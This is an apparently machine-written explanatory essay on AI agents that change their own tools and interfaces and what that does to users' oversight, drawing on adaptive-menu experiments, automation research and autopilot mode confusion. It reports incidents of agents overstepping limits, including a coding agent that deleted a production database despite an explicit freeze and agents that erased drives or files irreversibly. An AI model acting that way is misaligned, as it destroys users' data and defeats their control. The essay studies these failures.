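# AI systems that change their own interfaces and tools, and what this does to users' oversight

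## What it means for an AI system to change its own interface

A computer system's interface is the set of things one can ask it to do and what it returns in response. For most of the history of computing, people designed interfaces and programs worked within them. Some AI systems now produce parts of their own interfaces by generating the screens people see, writing the tools they use to act, or changing the settings that govern their behavior. People who supervise such a system rely partly on their memory of what it does and where it shows its work, and a change to the interface can make that memory wrong.

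In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools) some emails to read about a damaged order. One version of the agent worked through the visible inbox by taking screenshots and clicking, which took 60 tool calls. Its first six clicks landed above the list of messages, and a click meant for the inbox opened the Starred folder. Another version had a tool that runs code inside a browser tab where the user has already logged in. It retrieved the senders, subjects and full text of every email as data in 12 calls, without a screenshot. An AI model had written this tool beforehand, after studying records of earlier attempts at practice tasks. The researchers chose these two runs to illustrate the mechanism, not as a controlled comparison, and the 12 calls don't include the work of building the tool.

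An agent that works on screen is slower but easier to watch, because each click and keystroke is visible as it happens and the user can step in. An agent that calls programs runs behind the scenes, and the user typically sees only the outcome. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast from how the two designs work, not from measurements of what users notice. The paper also notes that agents that call programs are easier to restrict, because an administrator can control access to each program separately. This is hard to do with a mouse pointer that can reach anything on the screen.

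### Three kinds of change

Agashe and colleagues define an interface as a triple ⟨c, A, O⟩, where c is the part of the computer it reaches, A is the language of requests it accepts and O is the language of observations it returns. For example, a graphical interface accepts clicks and returns pictures, while a shell accepts typed commands and returns text. They wrote the definition for agents, but it also fits a person at a screen. An agent in use usually has a human-facing interface, which the user sees and operates, and an agent-facing interface, through which the agent does its work. The harness is the software around the model that runs its requests and sets its permissions and budgets. In the mailbox case the harness stayed fixed, so the agent gained new operations but no new permissions.

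Changes to the human-facing interface are the familiar kind. *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008) summarises the SUPPLE project, in which software copied frequently used functions into a special area of the window. Users could also drag a setting, such as two-sided printing, to wherever they wanted it. A manufacturer can also change an interface for everyone, as Microsoft did in 2007 when it replaced the toolbars and menus of Office with the Ribbon. Researchers call an interface adaptive if the system itself changes it during use, and adaptable if only the user does.

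The agent-facing interface can change while the user's screen stays the same. Until recently, the provider's engineers did nearly all the work of changing it. They read records of failed attempts, wrote new operations by hand and shipped them in the next release. In the mailbox example, a model did this work instead. Users also change the agent-facing interface when they connect an agent to another account or install an extra tool.

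An AI system's behaviour can also change while its screen stays the same. A provider can cause this by replacing the model or altering a default, and a user can cause it by editing a standing instruction. The AI can also cause it by carrying information over from earlier sessions. For example, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT began to address people by first names that it had inferred and they had never given, even where they had switched off its memory.

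Users can be warned about a change only if someone knows about it, so it matters who makes the change. Users know about the changes they make themselves. Providers can date and announce their updates, though they may not do so. When one model writes a tool for another, it is possible that no person has read it.

### Mental models, modes and oversight

A mental model is a person's working picture, right or wrong, of what a system can do and what it will do next. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats and found two theories of how they work. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, and a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. The valve theory contradicts engineering knowledge,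 but Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held it and thought it might serve them perfectly well in everyday use.

Predictability is how easily users can understand the rule by which a system changes or acts. Gajos and colleagues call an adaptive algorithm predictable if it follows a strategy users can easily model in their heads, such as promoting the most recently used items. An interface can therefore change constantly and still be predictable. For example, a phone's list of recent calls changes with every call, and almost everyone understands why.

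A mode is a system state that determines what an action does. A phone's volume button, for example, may adjust the ringer or the music, depending on what the phone is doing. Under the interface designer Jef Raskin's definition, reproduced in DePaul University's course notes *Modes*, an interface is modal for a gesture if its response depends on the current state and the user's attention is not on that state. Someone who means to correct the time on an alarm clock may change the alarm instead because they didn't notice which mode the clock was in. Mode confusion is believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another. The best-known cases come from cockpits.

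Oversight is a person's ability to notice what a system is doing, judge it, and stop, correct or undo it in time. A driving instructor, for example, needs both a view of the road and a second brake pedal to have oversight of a learner.

### A chain of four links

People who worry about self-changing interfaces tend to state a single claim, that change weakens oversight. For change to weaken oversight by way of the user's expectations, four things have to happen in order:

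1. The system changes.
2. The user's mental model goes out of date.
3. The user, relying on the old model, mispredicts what the system will do.
4. The user misses an error or intervenes wrongly.

Each link needs its own evidence. Researchers can confirm from a log that a menu item moved without learning whether anyone still expected it in the old place. They can also find through a questionnaire that users hold a false belief, even if it never affects what those users do. One of Kempton's informants, Bill, wrongly thought that turning the thermostat right up would warm the house faster. But he also felt that cranking up the heat was sinful, so he sometimes set the temperature he wanted and waited, as an engineer would have advised. With other devices, acting on a false belief can backfire. In an example from *When Mental Models Grow Cold* (2020), someone who pushes the panel of a revolving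 door to hurry it along may trigger the security mechanism and stop the door.

Kempton's study also shows how easily a researcher can mistake evidence of what people do for evidence of what they believe. Automatic recorders logged thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey houses for two years. In one house, somebody moved the dial almost every waking hour, as a believer in the valve theory might. But Kempton had not interviewed those residents, and conceded that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce a similar record. Logs of AI use likewise record what users did but not what they expected.

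A bad outcome is not reliable evidence that an AI system has changed its interface. A user can miss an error because they are tired or because the screen never showed it, even if the system has not changed recently.

### Shneiderman and Maes, 1997

Interface researchers were arguing about software that adapts itself long before language models. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates its authors held that year. Ben Shneiderman wanted people to work directly on visible objects, with quick, reversible actions and feedback within a tenth of a second, a style he had named direct manipulation in 1982. One of his demonstrations plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. Odd lines in the plot looked like a bug but turned out to be groups brought in on the same day after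 drug busts. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. He was more concerned about responsibility, and argued that users who understand and control an interface can answer for what they do with it.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, defended software agents that learn a user's habits, take the initiative and keep running while the user does something else. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen, that its users had little training, and that they had more and more to keep track of. At some point, Maes argued, people have to delegate, as they do with car repairs. An agent from Maes's group would sell a second-hand CD for its owner, asking $12 at first, going no lower than $9, and taking up to two months.

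Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than their billing as opponents suggests. Maes wanted agents to sit beside ordinary interfaces, with users free to bypass them. She said that for agents to succeed, users must understand what the agent does and where its limits lie, and must never feel out of control, even when they hand over tasks. Shneiderman said he could have written the slide listing these conditions himself, and conceded "half a point" on adaptation. When a computer saves a file, it manages disk space and compression in ways that vary each time, but the user neither sees this nor needs to, because the same file comes back. On this view, adaptation "below the table" is fine as long as the user can still predict what the system will do.

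That test is more useful than a general rule for or against change. The mail-fetching tool passes if the same emails arrive and nothing else happens. A tool that also marks them as read fails, as does a model update that makes an old instruction produce something new, even if both run smoothly.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed more about high-stakes uses. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that the group had kept to applications where mistakes would do little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page. Shneiderman answered that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could have helped them. Agents that spend money and delete files are closer in risk to cockpit and medical systems than to web page suggestions.

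### Bainbridge's ironies

Supervising automation is hard even when the automation never changes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. It argues that designers automate whatever they know how to automate, partly because they consider human operators unreliable, yet leave those same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

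People are poorly suited to both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The computer got the work because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a human can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they occur and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People are even less suited to taking over, because manual skill fades without practice and a failure calls for more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. *The ironies of automation still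 going strong at 30*, a later review built on case studies, found that the same ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

A user who stops watching an agent after a month of good results may have stopped because it is hard to keep monitoring a system that rarely fails, a problem Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation". Anyone who blames a lapse of oversight on a changed interface has to account for this possibility.

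Bainbridge was cautious about another researcher's suggestion that a computer might work out what kind of skill an operator was using and switch the displays to match. Bainbridge wrote that "we do not know how confused operators would be" by display changes outside their control, but guessed that they would need time to adjust, as they do when they move from monitoring to controlling. Bainbridge also warned that a display ideal for normal running can hide the start of a fault, and was more hopeful about letting operators design their own displays.

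One of Bainbridge's remedies applies directly to the two mail-reading agents. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. The clicking agent came closer to doing this, though largely by accident.

### What people need in order to oversee an agent

Unlike Bainbridge's operators, people who use AI agents often have neither training nor a machine with a fixed job. To study what goes wrong for these users, Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people. They sorted these into 12 overlapping types of failure, including failures of visibility, control and repair.

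Visibility means that users can tell what the agent is doing, has done and will do next. It was missing in 38 incidents. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.

Control, the ability to pause, redirect or limit the agent, was lacking in 81 incidents. In one, a company founder explicitly told a Replit coding agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted the production database anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent can override a prohibition typed into a prompt because it weighs the prohibition like any other request. People also need time to exercise control. In a further 60 incidents, they could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved agents working with high autonomy. One agent wiped a database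 and its backups in about nine seconds.

Repair failed in 42 incidents. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent, trying out a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put the person back. Adding an undo button afterwards would not have helped in either case, because undoing an action depends on what the action left intact.

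Changes to an agent's tools and settings matter for oversight even when the model stays the same, because what users can see, stop or undo depends heavily on the agent's setup as well as its model. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the same agent had been set up so that it could only report, it would have returned a list.

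The counts describe publicly reported incidents, which lean towards severe harm and consumer products, and they give no rate for agents in general. The visibility figure is probably the least reliable, since failures that nobody notices rarely reach a database. Wang and colleagues coded each incident by stage and autonomy, but not by whether the interface had recently changed, so the collection cannot be used to test the four-link chain. Its closest evidence is a group of 56 incidents in which an agent's behaviour drifted over repeated use. In one, customers talked a Claude agent running an office vending business into lowering prices and giving away stock over three weeks, until the business went broke. The drift was visible in the accumulated results but not in any single exchange. Wang and colleagues note that users who expect an agent to behave as it did before use that expectation to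 decide what to stop checking and how long to leave the agent unattended.

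## Menus and toolbars that rearrange themselves

Researchers have measured how software that rearranges itself affects people's expectations, but mostly with menus and toolbars, where a mistake delays the user by a second or two.

### Office 2000's short menus

In Office 2000, Microsoft redesigned the menus so that clicking one opened a short version with only some of its commands. To see the long version, the user had to rest the mouse on the menu for a few seconds or click an arrow at the bottom. If the user chose a command from the long version, it appeared in the short one the next time the menu opened. A command that went unused for long enough dropped out of the short version but stayed in the long one. Microsoft wrote the rule for these changes, and each copy of the program applied it to its own user's habits, so two colleagues could open the same menu and see different commands.

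To do this, the program kept a record of what each person chose. Findlater and McGrenere (2004) noted in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* that users could not view or edit this record. They could only erase it or turn the feature off. Users could find a missing command in the long menu, but could not look up why it had disappeared or which one would disappear next.

Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) report in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* that the menus provoked strong reactions, some favourable and some hostile, but their evidence was only anecdotal. Findlater and McGrenere cite an earlier field study in which people tried Word 2000's self-adjusting menus and a version they could customise. In that study, 65% preferred the customised version, 15% preferred the self-adjusting menus, and 20% asked for menus that never changed.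 But the customised version was also much sparser, as Gajos and colleagues pointed out, so people may have liked having fewer buttons.

### Fixed, self-adjusting and user-arranged menus

When Shneiderman and Maes debated in 1997 whether users or software should adapt the interface, nobody had compared how fast people work under each arrangement. Findlater and McGrenere later did so with split menus, which put a few commands above a dividing line and the rest below. The design came from *Split menus* (Sears and Shneiderman, 1994). Moving the most frequently used commands to the top cut selection times by 17% to 58% in that paper's two field studies, depending on the site and the menu. However, the researchers set the layout only once and did not change it afterward.

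Findlater and McGrenere recruited 27 undergraduates, who each used three split menus with room for four commands at the top:

- In the static menu, the top four were the commands that the task would require most often, and they never changed.
- In the adaptable menu, the top section started empty and participants filled it themselves by clicking arrows.
- In the adaptive menu, the program chose the four and could change them after every selection.

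The adaptive menu reserved two of its top places for frequently used commands and two for recently used ones. When a participant chose a command from the lower section, it moved to the top at once as a recent command. To make room, the program compared the recent command that had gone unused longest with the frequent command that had the fewest uses, and moved down whichever had been used less. If the frequent command moved down, the recent one took its place. Findlater and McGrenere wanted the rule to be as predictable as possible, and it is short. But to work out which command would move down next, a user would have had to remember how often, and in what order, they had used the commands at the top.

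The selections came from 20 weeks of logs of an administrative assistant's work in Word. Findlater and McGrenere disguised the commands so that participants couldn't rely on knowing Word. For example, "New" in the File menu became "Paris" in a menu of cities. With each menu, participants made 200 selections, took a short break and repeated them. They could arrange the adaptable menu only during the break, and the main comparison used the second round.

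In that round, participants averaged 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The adaptive menu was slower than the static one whatever order people tried them in. It was also 27 to 29 seconds slower than the adaptable menu, except among participants who tried the adaptable menu first. Four of the five people who failed to customise or didn't seem to understand how were in that group, probably because they had not yet seen how much a well-chosen top section helps. The 22 who did customise took 301 seconds with the menus they had arranged and 302 with the static ones. Error counts were nearly the same for all three menus.

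Fifteen participants preferred the adaptable menu, eight the adaptive menu and four the static one. Fifteen found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and six complained that it was inconsistent. Its supporters made the fair point that it was fast for novices, who don't yet know where items are.

The experiment put the adaptive menu at rather a disadvantage against the static menu, which held the right four commands because the researchers had looked up the task in advance. Designers of real software can't do that. In the first round, before participants had customised it, the adaptable menu was in effect an ordinary Word menu. Participants took 411 seconds with it and 354 seconds with the adaptive menu. Some of that difference arose because the adaptive menu also started with the ideal four commands, but a self-adjusting menu may well be faster than the menu most people would otherwise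 have.

Split menus did very well in 1994 but much worse in 2004. Gajos and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how often the menus changed. Sears and Shneiderman's menus changed once per user or once per session, while the later menu could change with every click, which made it harder to predict.

### Accuracy and predictability

In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested whether unpredictability slows people down by comparing a toolbar that changes at random with one that follows a simple rule. The 23 participants knew Office-style software well. The researchers added a toolbar with eight buttons to the upper right of the Word window. On each turn, participants saw a picture of a button and had to click the real one, either in its usual place inside a pop-up menu or on the extra toolbar, if it was there. The toolbar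 was far enough away that they had to move their eyes to check it.

The researchers varied the toolbar's accuracy and the rule for filling it. They set accuracy, the share of turns on which the toolbar held the button the participant needed, at 50% or 70%. The predictable toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons. The unpredictable one changed at random, to stand in for a complex algorithm whose workings users cannot follow. Because the researchers had fixed the sequence of buttons beforehand, they could make both toolbars equally accurate. Every participant used all four combinations, clicking 60 buttons in each.

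| Toolbar | Task time | Use when it held the right button | "In control" (out of 7) | Knew when it would help (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 s | 69% | 3.19 | 1.95 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 s | 89% | 4.27 | 2.64 |
| Most recently used, 50% accurate | 199 s | 73% | 4.41 | 3.24 |
| Most recently used, 70% accurate | 177 s | 84% | 5.05 | 4.24 |

Raising the toolbar's accuracy from 50% to 70% cut the average task time from 197 to 177 seconds. Participants also relied on the toolbar more, using it 86% of the time when it held the right button, up from 71%. Whether the toolbar was random or predictable had no significant effect on either measure. People took 186 seconds with the random toolbars and 188 with the predictable ones.

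The rule did affect how well people felt they understood the toolbar. On average, they rated their feeling of control at 4.73 out of 7 with the predictable version and 3.73 with the random one. Their agreement with the statement "I knew when the extra toolbar would have what I needed" rose from 2.30 with the random version to 3.74 with the predictable one. That is still slightly below the middle of the scale, although most participants could describe the rule correctly afterwards. They may have understood the rule but been unable to apply it quickly, because doing so requires remembering the last eight buttons.

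People's feeling of control also rose with accuracy, from 3.80 to 4.66, so it is poor evidence of understanding. They felt almost as much in control of a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time as of a predictable one that was right half the time. They judged overall accuracy very well, estimating the 50% and 70% levels at 50.0% and 69.0% on average. People using the random toolbar therefore had little idea when it would be right, even though they could tell how often it was.

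After using a random toolbar, 11 of the 23 participants said without prompting that it was random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable. Yet in interviews, participants often assumed that the algorithm was trying to "guess" or "help". Someone who believes this has less reason to treat an odd result as a fault, though Gajos and colleagues did not test whether this belief made anyone more forgiving.

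The only sign that predictability changed what people did came from eye tracking of 16 participants in extra rounds after the main experiment. People looked at the random toolbar first and failed to find the button there 41% of the time, compared with 34% for the predictable toolbar. Someone who always checked the toolbar first would have failed 40% of the time, so people seem to have used the predictable toolbar's rule to skip some pointless glances. The sample was small, and any time they saved was too little to show up in the main results.

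Of the four toolbars, people used the random one with 70% accuracy most readily, yet they rated their knowledge of when it would help at just 2.64. A company that tracked only speed and usage would have found nothing wrong with it. The maker of any AI product can miss the same problem if it judges updates by how quickly users finish and how often they come back, because those measures can improve while users get worse at predicting the system.

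A puzzling toolbar is still far from a failure of oversight. Each set of clicks lasted between two and a half and five minutes, a wasted glance did little harm, and the ordinary menus were always available. Participants didn't have to check the toolbar's work or decide whether to stop it, so they had no error to miss. Random behaviour is also a worst case, because a real learning algorithm has regularities that people might pick up over weeks of use. And participants' mental models of the random toolbar didn't go out of date, since it never had a rule for them to learn. The experiment therefore bears on whether people can predict a changing interface, which is the third link in the chain from change to lost oversight, but it doesn't test the fourth.

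### Features that people stop noticing

An interface that puts the right commands in front of people gives them less reason to look at the others. Findlater and McGrenere (2007) tested for this effect in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*. They split 30 people who had never made a presentation in PowerPoint into three groups and gave them a simple task that took about 15 minutes. One group had the full program, with 260 commands in its menus and toolbars. Another had a minimal version with 44. The third had a marked version, which displayed most of the commands but blocked all except those 44, and the blocked commands had faded icons marked with a small "x".

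Everyone then did a longer task in the full program, followed by a memory test. The test listed 20 real commands that neither task had required and five that the researchers had made up, such as "Assign Slide Manager". To correct for guessing, they subtracted the share of fake commands that a person claimed to remember from the share of real ones. After this correction, people who had used the full program throughout recognised an average of 7.1 of the 20 commands, compared with 3.1 for the minimal group and 6.2 for the marked group. The marked group's score was not significantly different from either of the others.

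The minimal group had found commands faster than the full group in the first task. Nine of the ten people in the minimal group said they would rather keep using the minimal version than the full one, so nobody would have learned of the drawback from their preferences.

But much of the gap in scores comes from the fake commands. The minimal group recognised 36% of the real commands, compared with the full group's 46%, but also claimed to remember 24% of the fake ones, compared with 10%. Lower awareness did not slow anyone down in the second task either, where the three groups took about equally long to find 18 advanced commands. Findlater and McGrenere thought this measure was probably too weak to pick up a difference, since novices need a long time to find advanced commands anyway. The software in this study also did not adapt itself, because the researchers decided which version people saw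 and when it changed.

Findlater and McGrenere later tested menus that did adapt. In *Impact of screen size on performance, awareness, and user satisfaction* (2008), 36 people used self-adjusting split menus on small and desktop-sized screens. One version predicted the next selection correctly about half the time and another 78% of the time, according to Cisternas's course slides, *Personalization*. People were more efficient with the more accurate menus but less aware of the items they had not needed.

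Cisternas also describes a follow-up in which 30 people practised with ordinary, less accurate and more accurate menus, then had to find items they had not selected during practice. The researchers added three items to the ordinary menus so that all the menus were equally long. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) reports that high accuracy made people worse at these new tasks. This is stronger evidence than the memory test, because the loss affected what people could do as well as what they could recall.

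Accurate predictions made people faster and less frustrated in the toolbar experiment, but they help partly by narrowing what people look at. The commands people overlook may include ones they will need when something goes wrong, such as a command that restores an earlier version of a document. Software that learns from everyday use is unlikely to promote a command that people need twice a year. None of these experiments tested people in an emergency, so the harm to oversight is an inference. Findlater and Gajos suggest that awareness of commands matters more in complex software whose users should eventually become experts, while quick access to the basics matters more in software that people open only now and then.

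### Copying and fading instead of moving

Designers have looked for ways to offer predictions without making people relearn where everything is. They are trying to preserve spatial stability, which means that things stay where the user last found them.

In their 2006 study, Gajos and colleagues compared three self-adjusting versions of Word's toolbars with one that never changed. The split version copied useful buttons to a separate toolbar and left the originals in place. The moving version pulled useful buttons out of pop-up menus and onto the main toolbar, which pushed the other buttons sideways. The third version left everything in place and highlighted useful buttons in magenta. In theory, the moving version should have saved the most effort, because every button it moved had been hard to reach.

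In the first experiment, 26 volunteers completed flowcharts, sorted quotations and edited posters. They clearly ranked the split version first, and several complained that they felt disoriented when the moving version took buttons out of menus. But the split version made no measurable difference to how fast they worked. In a second experiment, eight researchers who simply clicked on one button after another were significantly faster with the split version than with the unchanging one. The moving version's advantage over the unchanging one fell just short of significance, and the split and moving versions did not differ significantly from each other. Findlater and Gajos later cited this study as showing that copying is faster than moving, which overstates the result. The evidence for copying over moving is mainly people's preferences and complaints.

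Copying also makes the adaptation optional. Findlater and Gajos call such designs elective, because the user can ignore the predictions and go to the usual place. In Windows XP, for example, the Start menu put shortcuts to frequently used programs on its first level and left the full list where it was. But people then have to look in two places. In the second 2006 experiment, participants passed over a correct copy 7% to 19% of the time. In the 2008 study, 10 of the 23 participants wished that the extra toolbar were closer to the original buttons.

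Optional predictions suit toolbars because a promoted button does nothing until someone clicks it, so users can prevent any harm from a bad prediction by ignoring it. Ignoring predictions would not protect the user of an agent that acts on them. Copying buttons also makes misunderstanding the rule for promoting them less harmful, but doesn't make the rule easier to understand.

*Ephemeral Adaptation* (Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to show predictions within the ordinary menu. When someone opens a menu of 16 items, the three that the software predicts the user is most likely to want appear immediately, and the other 13 fade in over half a second. Every item stays in its usual position, and the menu looks normal once the fade ends. The technique relies on a finding from perception research that sudden appearances draw the eye and gradual ones do not. In a pilot test,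 an early version that showed the remaining items all at once after a brief delay did not seem to help, and three of the four participants preferred a normal menu.

The researchers tested the fading menus on 48 people in two experiments. When the predictions were right 79% of the time, people were faster than with ordinary menus. When the predictions were right half the time, speeds did not differ significantly. Wrong predictions slowed people down because they had to wait for the item they wanted to become legible, but not by enough to make the menus slower overall.

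In the second experiment, the fading menus were also faster than menus that highlighted the predicted items in colour, which were not significantly faster than ordinary ones. But 12 of the 24 participants liked the highlighted menus best, while eight preferred the fading menus and four the ordinary ones. Findlater and colleagues measured speed, errors and satisfaction, but not awareness, so it remains unclear whether people are more aware of the 13 items that fade in than of those a split menu leaves at the bottom.

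## Autopilots that change mode without the pilot noticing

Misjudging an autopilot is more dangerous than misjudging a toolbar, which only wastes a glance. The pilot can climb through the altitude that air traffic control assigned and into another aircraft's airspace. In the 1980s and 1990s, as computers took over more of the flying, researchers studied how pilots lose track of an autopilot that changes its own state.

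An autopilot has several modes, each for a different task. Vertical speed mode makes the plane climb or descend at a rate the pilot has chosen, such as 2,000 feet per minute, and altitude hold mode keeps it level. Pilots choose modes on a control panel and read the current ones from short labels on their displays. The Boeing 737-300 also had a flight management system, a computer that could follow a whole planned route, and it gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

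The autopilot sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot. It does this when the aircraft reaches a target, because a climb to 5,000 feet has to end in level flight. It also changes mode to protect the aircraft. If a 737-300 pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the airspeed drifts out of its safe range, and the system switches to a mode that restores the speed and lets the rate of climb vary. Pilots would have more to do if they had to command each change.

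The autopilot follows the same rules on every flight, whereas an adaptive menu learns from its user. But to predict the next mode, a pilot must know the rule and notice that its conditions have been met.

### What pilots reported and what they missed

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. They asked the pilots to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them, and 135 replied. Pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded, most often the switch out of vertical speed mode. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of automatic climbs and descents, including nine in which the aircraft did not start descending when the pilots expected.

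A further 54 reports arose because the airline's aircraft ran three slightly different versions of the software, and an instruction typed in the format for one version could fail in another. The computer then displayed only "Invalid Entry", which did not help pilots find the right format. This often happened when they were short of time, and in some cases it contributed to the aircraft missing an assigned altitude. Of Sarter and Woods's findings, this is the closest to the effect of a software update, because what a pilot had learned on one aircraft could be wrong on the next. The counts come from pilots who chose to respond, so they don't show how often any of these problems occurred.

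Sarter and Woods then watched 20 volunteer pilots make a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built awkward events into the flight and asked questions during its quiet stretches. Few pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most struggled with rarer ones.

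One question was how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle when they described the procedure. The other four mentioned it at once, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

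The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main display showed the loss only by removing some of its symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even while looking directly at the display, although Sarter and Woods did not time them precisely. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

These results are good evidence that experienced pilots had wrong or incomplete mental models. They are weaker evidence about what pilots would do in an emergency, because many of the findings come from spoken answers about hypothetical events. They also don't show that anyone's mental model had gone out of date. Apart from the software versions, the system had not changed since the pilots learned it, and most of the gaps had probably been there from the start.

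How well pilots understand an autopilot also depends on what it is doing. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event.

### How a surprise develops

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) report, drawing on their earlier work with Charles Billings, that the risk is greatest when three things coincide: the system acts without having just been given a command, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

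A surprise begins when the crew is wrong about what the autopilot is set to do, perhaps because a mode has changed. Although the displays usually contain the information, crews usually discover the mismatch only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter add that such mismatches occur occasionally in ordinary flying and mostly do no harm.

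Researchers disagree about how to explain automation surprises. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts explanations based on one person's thinking with explanations based on how people and machines jointly make sense of a situation. Woods and Sarter are closer to the second view, since they treat a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between pilot and machine, not a fault in either.

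In a few accidents, the crew noticed the mode change too late. Sarter and Woods discuss an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The autopilot on that aircraft entered a mode called open descent if the pilot chose a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target. In this mode, the engines idled and the autopilot maintained speed by descending. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was within those 200 feet, and so had no reason to expect a new mode. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened.

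Another A320, operated by Air Inter, hit a mountain near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. Pilots of this type could set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, with the same knob and display window. An angle of 3.3 degrees looked much like a speed of 3,300 feet per minute. The French commission of inquiry established that the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, when about 800 would have been normal, and that the crew did not correct it. The commission did not establish why with certainty, but considered it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or selected the wrong value, and highly unlikely that the control panel had failed. If the crew did confuse the modes, the autopilot would have stayed in the mode it was already in, rather than changing mode without a command.

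### A climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

A less serious incident shows more exactly how an autopilot can do something the pilot doesn't expect. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described five cases in which crews strayed from their assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) analysed one of these cases in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

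The autopilot's pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, for example at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. A separate setting, altitude capture, makes the aircraft stop climbing at the altitude the pilot has set. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot enters a levelling-off mode to end the climb smoothly. It also switches altitude capture off, because the levelling-off mode has replaced it.

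The crew were at 2,100 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000, which switched capture on, and chose a vertical speed of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the plane passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot began levelling off and switched capture off. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing set to stop the climb.

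The captain noticed as the aircraft passed its target altitude and said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded. The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had been on and the autopilot had switched it off. The only sign of this was a label that had gone blank, which nobody could have read in a tenth of a second.

Rushby represented both the autopilot and a plausible mental model as state machines. A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in, with rules for moving between them. In the mental model, the pilot thinks only about whether there is a limit on the climb. Rushby's version has a button for capture, but otherwise follows the incident closely:

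| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture switches on, or off if it was on | Limit switches on, or off if it was on |
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Mode changes; capture stays as it was | Limit stays as it was |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | If capture is on, the mode becomes levelling-off and capture switches off | Nothing changes |
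| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If the mode is levelling-off or capture is on, the mode becomes altitude hold and capture switches off | Limit switches off |

The pilot's version leaves out the levelling-off mode. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a useful mental model omits details that make no difference. To find out whether this one makes a difference, one can feed the events of the incident to both machines:

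| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture | Will the climb stop? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain dials in 5,000 feet and a vertical speed | Vertical speed | On | Yes | Yes |
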